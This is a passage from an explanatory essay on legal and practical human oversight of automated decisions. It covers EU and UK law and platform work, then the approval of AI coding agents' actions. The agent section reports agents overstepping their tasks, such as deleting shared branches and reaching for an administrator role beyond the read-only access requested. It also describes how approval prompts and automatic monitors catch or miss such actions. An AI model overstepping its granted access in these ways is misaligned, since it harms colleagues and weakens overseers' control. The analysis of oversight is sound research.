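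The AI Act also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. For that reason, it probably would not have covered Poland's profiling tool, and it might not cover a fraud detector like ERAF, depending on where the detector's rules come from. The GDPR, by contrast, covers automated decisions of any kind.

### Postponed to December 2027

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms this date. The National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among these uses. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, start in 2028.

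The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explain the delay. The technical standards that developers need were late, and so were the national authorities that would supervise them. That is a fair reason for some delay, since a company can hardly design a product to a standard that does not exist. But a company can employ a competent reviewer and give her authority without a technical standard, so lawmakers could have let that duty start on time.

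The text of the amendments, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 alone. Three other changes affect oversight:

- Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now have to take measures to support the development of this "AI literacy", and need not guarantee any particular level.
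- For AI in some regulated products, the Commission may limit several duties, including Article 14, where the law on those products protects people at least as well. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. Article 26 is not among the duties it may limit, so a hospital would still have to appoint competent overseers for high-risk screening software.
- Public bodies and some companies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. Where their data protection assessment already covers a point, they can now refer to it or copy from it.

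The literacy change matters less for reviewers of high-risk systems than for other staff, because Article 26 will still require reviewers to have training. For someone who uses an ordinary chatbot to draft letters to claimants, the general duty may be the only one that applies.

Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to AI that is high-risk because it is a safety component of a car or aircraft, and Article 14 is not one of them. Article 14 would therefore not have protected the woman in Uber's test car even if she had been working in Europe. Any duty to design her job better would have to come from the law on vehicles or on safety at work.

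### How much of "human in command" became law

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, does not use the phrase "human in command", which the expert group defined in its 2019 guidelines. Most of the article's requirements concern a person in or on the loop, who watches a system that somebody else has chosen. The closest it comes to command is requiring that the overseer be able to decide, in a particular situation, not to use the system.

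Other parts of the Act go further. Its bans take some decisions away from companies. For example, employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This is close to the European Economic and Social Committee's 2017 position that society should decide whether machines do certain jobs. The Act also requires some organisations, including banks that use AI to judge creditworthiness, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they score anybody.

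Workers have much less say. An employer must inform them and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work, but the Act does not require it to ask for their agreement. Amsterdam's Participation Council had more influence, since officials consulted it and changed the model in response, but it still could not stop the project. The counter-opinion of 2025 argued that EU law already follows the human-in-command principle. That is true for employers, who decide whether to use a system, within limits set by elected lawmakers, but not for the people who work with the system or the people it is used to judge.

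### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone further for people who find work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number at about 43 million and describes companies that use algorithms to hire and dismiss them, assign tasks and set pay. Drivers in the research said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. In 2020 an Italian court found that Deliveroo's system reduced couriers' access to shifts when they missed work, even if they were ill or on strike.

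The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, presumes that people are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Its rules on algorithms also protect most people who are genuinely self-employed. Four of them concern human involvement:

- **Closing accounts.** A human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm.
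- **Explanation and review.** Workers can get an explanation of decisions that an automated system made or supported, and can ask the platform to review them. It must reply within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, it must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation.
- **Evaluation.** At least every two years, the platform must evaluate the effects of such decisions on workers, with their representatives taking part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or an infringement of workers' rights, it must act, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it.
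- **Overseers.** The platform must have enough staff to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat these people for doing that job.

The directive avoids the main weakness of Article 22, because the rights to explanation and review also cover decisions that software only supported. A driver would keep these rights even if two employees in Krakow had approved the closure of the account. The rule on closing accounts also has no exception for consent or for decisions necessary to a contract, and it applies to temporary blocks as well as permanent ones. Platforms that want to suspend drivers at night will have to pay people to work at night, which seems reasonable because a suspension takes away a driver's income.

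The directive forbids punishing overseers for using their judgement. This rule addresses what went wrong at naviHealth, if its former employees are right that they could lose their jobs for departing from the forecasts. An employer that hires people for their judgement and then punishes them for using it treats them as tools and, in the terms of Nussbaum's list, denies their autonomy. The rule therefore protects the reviewer for her own sake, as well as the driver, who benefits if she dares to say that the software is wrong. The AI Act has no equivalent rule. The loan officer could argue that her manager's questions deprive her of the authority that Article 26 requires, but a platform's overseer would have a clearer case under the directive.

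This protection covers only people whom the platform has charged with oversight and evaluation. A platform might claim that the staff who sign account closures have a different job, especially if they work for a contractor, as the content moderators in Nairobi did. A manager could also punish an overseer for being slow instead of for disagreeing, because reading a file properly takes longer than approving it. National lawmakers could prevent both problems by extending the protection to everyone who decides about an account and by limiting how many cases they handle in a day.

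The directive also does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision. If clicking a button were enough, the Krakow team would have met the requirement. Courts will probably borrow the tests they have developed under the GDPR. Rijo also mentions the Dutch authority's 2025 draft guidance on meaningful human intervention, under which reviewers need real authority to overrule the system.

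Fairwork (2026), a research project that rates platforms' working conditions, found that Glovo, Pyszne.pl and the childcare platform Babysits could already show an effective process for workers in Poland to appeal against low ratings, missing payments and deactivations. It could not find evidence that workers for Bolt, Uber, Uber Eats and Wolt could reach a person within a reasonable time, though this does not prove that they can't.

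### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to a count by the news site EUobserver that Haász (2026) reports. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft.

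The delay leaves workers with fewer rights than the directive provides. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, which apply directly, but a worker generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until the worker's country has passed a law implementing it. A courier in Berlin whose account is deactivated today can rely on Article 22 of the GDPR if no person was involved in the decision. If a person approved it, the courier has to persuade a court that the approval was only a formality, as the Uber drivers did. An overseer in Berlin who overrides the software has no special protection yet.

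The Court of Justice can fine governments that implement EU directives late, although this usually takes a long time. In 2025 it fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive that protects whistleblowers. National laws also differ in quality, and the Platform Work Directive lets countries give workers more protection than it requires. Estonia, the home of Bolt, has passed a Platform Work Act. Whether such laws help will depend on details like who counts as an overseer and whether inspectors ask platforms for their records.

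### Britain defines "meaningful" and relaxes the ban

The drivers in the Amsterdam case were mostly British and sued there because Uber has its European headquarters in the city. When they won, James Farrar of Worker Info Exchange, the group that supported them, called it a "bittersweet victory" because the UK government was planning a bill to weaken the same protections at home. The bill never became law, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made a similar change.

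The British act defines a solely automated decision more clearly than the GDPR does. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. A symbolic review would therefore not count as meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful, so they could require a minimum standard or accept a very low one.

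However, failing the test now has milder consequences. The old law prohibited significant decisions made solely by machine, apart from the three exceptions. The new one generally allows them if the organisation informs the person, lets them respond and contest the decision, and provides human intervention when they ask. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information. A company in Britain could now block a driver automatically and offer a human review afterwards, whereas the Platform Work Directive requires a person to decide first.

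The British approach has some merit. A company that openly automates a decision and offers a good appeal may treat people better than one that employs staff to approve the software's decisions without properly reviewing them. It also wastes less staff time. But the approach relies on people to appeal, and few of the American patients whose insurers refused to pay did so. A driver who has been without income for a week may join another app instead of appealing.

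In a report published on 14 September 2026, the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights said that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee thought a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to form a view not simply shaped by the software. It also recommended an AI bill, prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent oversight body. The government is free to reject these recommendations.

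Crick, chief scientific adviser at a UK government department but writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. He also says that the person affected by the decision must know that AI played a part, understand enough to challenge the decision and have somewhere to take the challenge. Even a law that made the reviewer's job work perfectly could leave this person unaware that there was anything to contest.

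### The International Labour Organization

The International Labour Organization (ILO) is the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers agree on labour standards. In January 2019 its Global Commission on the Future of Work recommended a "human-in-command" approach to AI, under which people take the final decisions that affect work. This definition is narrower than the European committee's of two years earlier, because someone who takes each final decision is in the loop but may have had no say in whether the system should exist. Uber could have described the Krakow team as humans in command under the ILO commission's definition.

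In 2026, the ILO adopted its first convention on platform work. Simet and Bacciarelli urge governments to ratify it and believe it would set a global minimum standard. That would be particularly valuable in countries such as Kenya, where data workers and moderators do work for companies abroad, though its value to them depends largely on whether the convention covers their jobs. A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and those that rely most on outsourcing contracts may be slow to ratify for fear of losing them.

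### Can the law require what people cannot do?

Legislators can require a company to appoint a competent reviewer, but they can't make that person good at noticing errors when the machine is usually right. Koulu (2020) raised this objection in *Human Control over Automation* while the EU was still preparing its AI legislation. She argued that EU policy documents recommended human control without taking account of decades of research on its shortcomings. She also warned that human control would be harder to challenge once it became a legal duty, and that people subject to automated decisions might get less protection than the law appeared to offer. Green later reached a similar conclusion.

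The AI Act partly addresses this objection, since it names automation bias and requires designers to take it into account. This is a modest advance on the documents Koulu examined. The objection is strongest where the reviewer has only the information the software has and is worse at the task. In such cases, the human check required by law may make decisions less accurate.

One reply is to expect less of the individual reviewer. Laux (2024), whose article on "institutionalised distrust" Crick summarises, asks whether the organisation gives the reviewer the information, incentives and support to do the job. This fits most of the failures in the earlier cases. Cigna's doctors, for example, were capable of catching mistakes, but they had to open the files to do so. Because lawmakers can't control reviewers' states of mind, Koulu's objection is a reason to focus regulation more on caseloads,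 access to records and punishments, which they can control.

Another reply is that human involvement has purposes besides accuracy. Koulu discusses the philosopher John Danaher's argument that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. On that view, a driver is entitled to deal with a person even if software would decide equally well. But this argument supports only real participation. A reviewer who never meets the driver and cannot explain the decision adds little to its legitimacy or its accuracy.

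The interview in the Uber case points to a task that people can do. The reviewer had to ask the driver what had happened and consider the answer, perhaps by checking it against a receipt or a map, rather than judge the fraud software's own data better than the software did. People make such inquiries at work every day, but software that has only the trip records cannot get the driver's account without asking somebody. Laws on human review would be more realistic if they required this kind of inquiry before a serious decision, at least where the person affected can add something that is not in the data.

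Lawmakers could also make companies prove that their human review works, as the Amsterdam court in effect did. Uber would then have to record how many accounts its software flagged, how many its staff left open, how long reviews took, how often staff spoke to the driver and how many closures it later reversed. It could also add invented cases to the queue, in which the driver was obviously innocent, to see whether reviewers caught them. If they did not, the company would have to change the reviewers' job or admit that the software was making the decisions.

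## People who approve the actions of AI agents

A programmer who works with an AI agent checks software that is working for her, whereas Uber's staff in Krakow checked software's conclusions about other people. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps. At each step it selects a tool, such as a web search or a computer command, and the result determines what it does next.

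Suppose an engineer at the bank asks a coding agent to find out why the loan application page loads slowly. The agent reads some files and proposes a command to test the page. The command appears on her screen, and she allows or refuses it. If she allows it, the computer runs it and the agent uses the output to propose something else, perhaps a change to a file, which she must also allow or refuse. In March 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, worked this way by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* pointed out that nobody could start a large task and walk away, because the agent would keep stopping for approval.

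The engineer can only allow or stop each command, so she is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, and her review of each request is trivial monitoring in Chiodo and colleagues' classification. But she has more control than the loan officer because she set the task and can change or abandon it.

Agents make mistakes that a person could catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. The decision subjects in cases like these are colleagues who never see the request.

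### A request every thirty seconds

If an agent needs approval every two minutes, its user gets 30 requests an hour, the same rate at which the loan officer receives files. An engineer with four such agents gets 120, or one every 30 seconds. Those figures are invented, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the real number at dozens or hundreds a day. Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it, according to Anthropic.

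Tasks have also become longer. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a reprint of an Anthropic study from February of that year, found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, although a typical stretch lasted only 45 seconds. By August, Anthropic was recommending its newer models for tasks that run for hours.

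Reading slowly hurts the engineer more directly than it hurts the loan officer. The agent does nothing until the engineer answers, so every careful reading delays her own work. Anthropic calls the usual result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

### What users do with the requests

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. That doesn't prove they are careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve most of them too. Their settings are better evidence of how careful they are. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the people using the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off.

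Experienced users rely on automatic approval more. The Decoder reports from the February study that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had used the tool about 750 times. According to the study, part of this increase may come from people changing the default settings to suit themselves. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, about 9% of the time compared with 5% for beginners. They seem to have moved from being in the loop to being on it. An interruption is better evidence of attention than an approval because the person must have been thinking about the task, even if she had only remembered something she forgot to ask for.

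*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. "Steering" could mean anything from correcting one line to redesigning a feature.

### One dangerous command

To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, though approving it did nothing harmful. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests.

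Anthropic also ran the same commands through "auto mode", in which a second AI model allows or blocks each action instead of the user. That model blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%.

In this test, having both the engineer and the software check every command would hardly have improved on the software alone. The testers refused only six commands that the software allowed, so together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. An engineer who knew that software was also checking might read even less carefully, a problem that Crootof and colleagues describe.

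The testers were working on code that was not theirs, and mistakes had no consequences for them, so engineers may do better on their own projects. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when people use it for longer tasks, so an independent replication would be valuable. Still, the gap is so large that these reservations are unlikely to reverse the result for routine requests.

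Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

The comparison is also with typical users, not careful ones. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted, the automatic check missed 17%, or about nine. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every command carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but it made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the user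 goes back to approving each step.

### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem is more fundamental than tedious requests. An overseer has to follow an agent's plan, tools and stated reasons, which appear faster than she can read them, while also trying to finish her own task, so she falls back on shortcuts. She also gets less practice at the work the agent does, and gradually loses the knowledge she would need to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an "irony of automation": the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures.

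The paper also suggests that the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate agents by whether users approve of their actions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour plans that are easy to skim, and users will have even less reason to think. This could happen without anyone intending it. The hypothesis is plausible, but the paper presents the loop as a possibility, not a measured effect.

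The evidence is strongest that people take shortcuts when they review an agent's work. Mitchell and colleagues cite research by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's experiment also found that people caught fewer problems as a session went on.

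Permanent loss of skill is harder to show. A fall from 17% to 5% within one session could be due to tiredness or habit, which a break might cure. Mitchell and colleagues also cite a study in which people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. They call this initial evidence, and writing an essay with AI differs from checking an agent's work. The medical studies of deskilling have mixed results. Much of this research concerns people who let AI do their work, so it supports a narrower claim than "oversight degrades the overseer". An engineer who writes half of her code herself and reviews an agent's work on the rest might keep her skills.

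Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The tools do differ in this way, but the experienced users who interrupt agents more often seem to have adapted to some extent. Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, because explanations can be wrong, can increase misplaced trust, and give a tired person more to read.

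Mitchell and colleagues recommend supplementing human review with automatic checks for matters that do not require judgement. But deciding whether a command is dangerous takes some judgement, and in Anthropic's experiment the software was far better at it than the testers. This weakens the case for trying to restore people's attention to every command, but has much less bearing on decisions about what the agent should be doing.

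### Help for the reviewer

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of support, some for developers to build into their agents and some for employers to provide:

| Kind of support | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The reviewer records her own view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" |
| Choosing which decisions need a person | The agent has limits agreed in advance, and the reviewer sees a finished piece of work as a whole |
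| Monitoring the review | The employer plants known errors to see if she notices, or checks whether reviews are getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same |
| Training | She regularly does the job without AI, and learns to notice when her attention is failing |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts |
| The reviewer's role | She has the right expertise, does not gain from approving, and has no output targets that discourage scrutiny |

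The list draws on research into automation, psychology and software design. Mitchell and colleagues call for more testing of how well such measures work with agents, and acknowledge that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. Some evidence from other fields is discouraging, since doctors who recorded their own answer first did no better in the heart-sound experiment. Mitchell and colleagues expect breaks, rotation and planted errors to be more dependable, because these do not rely on people noticing their own tiredness.

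Planted errors can reveal when people have stopped reading, as Anthropic's use of them on its testers showed. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a missed error should trigger a break or retraining. They warn that planting errors is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. That would usually be unfair. About 95% of Anthropic's testers missed the dangerous command after 50 requests, so an employer who disciplined engineers for missing one at that stage would punish nearly all of them for how the job was designed.

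The last row of the table is the hardest to put into practice. The engineer who gave the agent its task wants the task finished, so she always gains from approving. A bank could have a colleague approve the most important actions, such as changes to customers' records, but it would have to pay for the colleague's time.

### Setting terms instead of approving steps

The alternative is to ask people to make fewer but more consequential decisions. One way is to limit what an agent may access or change. In auto mode, Claude Code can read files freely. It can also edit files inside the project without a check, because programmers keep a history of their files and can undo changes. Most other actions go through an automatic check, unless a narrow rule already allows them. Users can specify which outside services they trust and add actions that the agent must never take. When somebody at Anthropic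 asked for read-only access to billing information, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the check blocked it.

Limits depend on someone foreseeing what could go wrong, and people tend to loosen limits that get in their way. For example, many Claude Code users wrote broad rules, and auto mode suspends the broadest of them for that reason.

Reviewing plans makes better use of what people know than reviewing individual requests. Claude Code can present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Plans describe the task in terms users understand and arrive rarely enough for users to read them. Many users who rejected a plan probably just wanted the work done differently, which is also a use of their judgement, so the 39% does not measure how many dangers they avoided. An engineer who sends back a plan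 with changes and gets a new one is having what Chiodo and colleagues call an involved interaction. The developers who took a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent would do show the weakness of relying on plans alone. Limits on the agent's actions still have to apply after the user approves a plan.

The right to stop an agent is essential, but it protects people only if someone notices a problem in time. An agent can delete a file in much less than the two to four seconds that Uber's test driver would have had. The right to stop an agent therefore works best when people can undo anything the agent is able to do.

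Sampling is another option. Suppose an agent takes 400 actions in a day and the engineer has an hour to review them. She can give each action nine seconds, or choose 20 at random and give each three minutes. Even if she reviews those 20 perfectly, her chance of seeing any particular dangerous action is 5%, about the same as the testers' late in a session. By then the action has already happened, so sampling is a poor way to prevent a single accident. But after 20 working days she will have studied 400 actions closely and will have a good idea of how often the agent goes beyond its instructions. She can use that to tighten its limits or decide whether to keep using it.

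### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft has proposed building some of these terms into the models it develops itself, through Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) gives the draft's length as 37 pages. *微软 AI 行为准则* (杨, 2026) reports that the company published it on 14 September 2026 and asked the public for comments over six weeks. In the draft, Microsoft says that humans must keep real control of AI, and that it will give up some of a model's capability or autonomy to achieve this.

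The models must not resist interruption, correction or shutdown. They must also not widen their own tasks or pursue goals that no person gave them, the rule that the agent in the "old branches" example needed. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) adds that they may not hide their reasoning. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

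This is a clear statement of human command, because it ranks the person's authority above finishing the job she ordered. But when a model stops at a limit, the engineer gets back unfinished work and has to complete it herself or widen the limit. If this happens often, she may respond as many Claude Code users have responded to permission requests.

The draft gives the person at the keyboard only part of this command. Microsoft sets some rules that neither users nor business customers can override, for example on weapons of mass harm and the safety of children. Business customers can adjust the models' behaviour within those rules, and their employees work with the result. Such rules are reasonable, since an engineer should not be able to authorise an attack on other people, but they mean that "human control" includes control by Microsoft. The public consultation, like Amsterdam's Participation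 Council, lets people give advice but not vote.

Microsoft has not trained its current models on the code. It intends to publish a revised version by the end of 2026 to guide models from 2027. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Axios that development can be slower if control requires it. If Microsoft releases a model that finishes fewer tasks than competitors' models because it follows the code, that would be one sign that he means it.

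### Do fewer decisions give people more control?

Engineers who have described approving an agent's steps mostly dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues quote one who found that it made the loop "stultifying" and another who complained of having to "babysit the outputs". In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer called Kai says, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time." He usually runs three or four sessions at once in auto mode and checks on them when he needs to. These are individual accounts, and Anthropic had a reason to publish Kai's, so they cannot show how common the feeling is. The quarter of sessions that began with approval requests switched off suggests that it is widespread. Kai still wants a say when the work affects other teams, so he goes back to checking each step when his agent reviews a code change on his behalf.

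Kai's arrangement is a good case for asking people to make fewer, more important decisions. He decides where to direct his attention and gives more of it to work that could harm people who have no control over the agent. He would probably protect them less well if he had already clicked through 200 requests that morning.

The same settings can leave an engineer with less control if somebody else chooses them. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. That may well be safer than letting each of them switch off approval requests. But a company that saves its engineers hundreds of interruptions can use the time to let them read plans properly and practise writing code without an agent, or to give each of them more agents to run.

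Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the team accepts them. Part of that difference may be due to the kind of engineer who adopts auto mode first. But if a team's output rose by a quarter and its reviewers worked the same hours, they would have 20% less time for each change. The tiring part of the job would then be approving finished code instead of approving commands, and the programmer in Doctorow's reverse centaur example, who must review impossible amounts of code, would be no better off. An engineer in that position needs to be able to tell her manager that she can properly supervise two agents but not ten, and to have the manager accept it.
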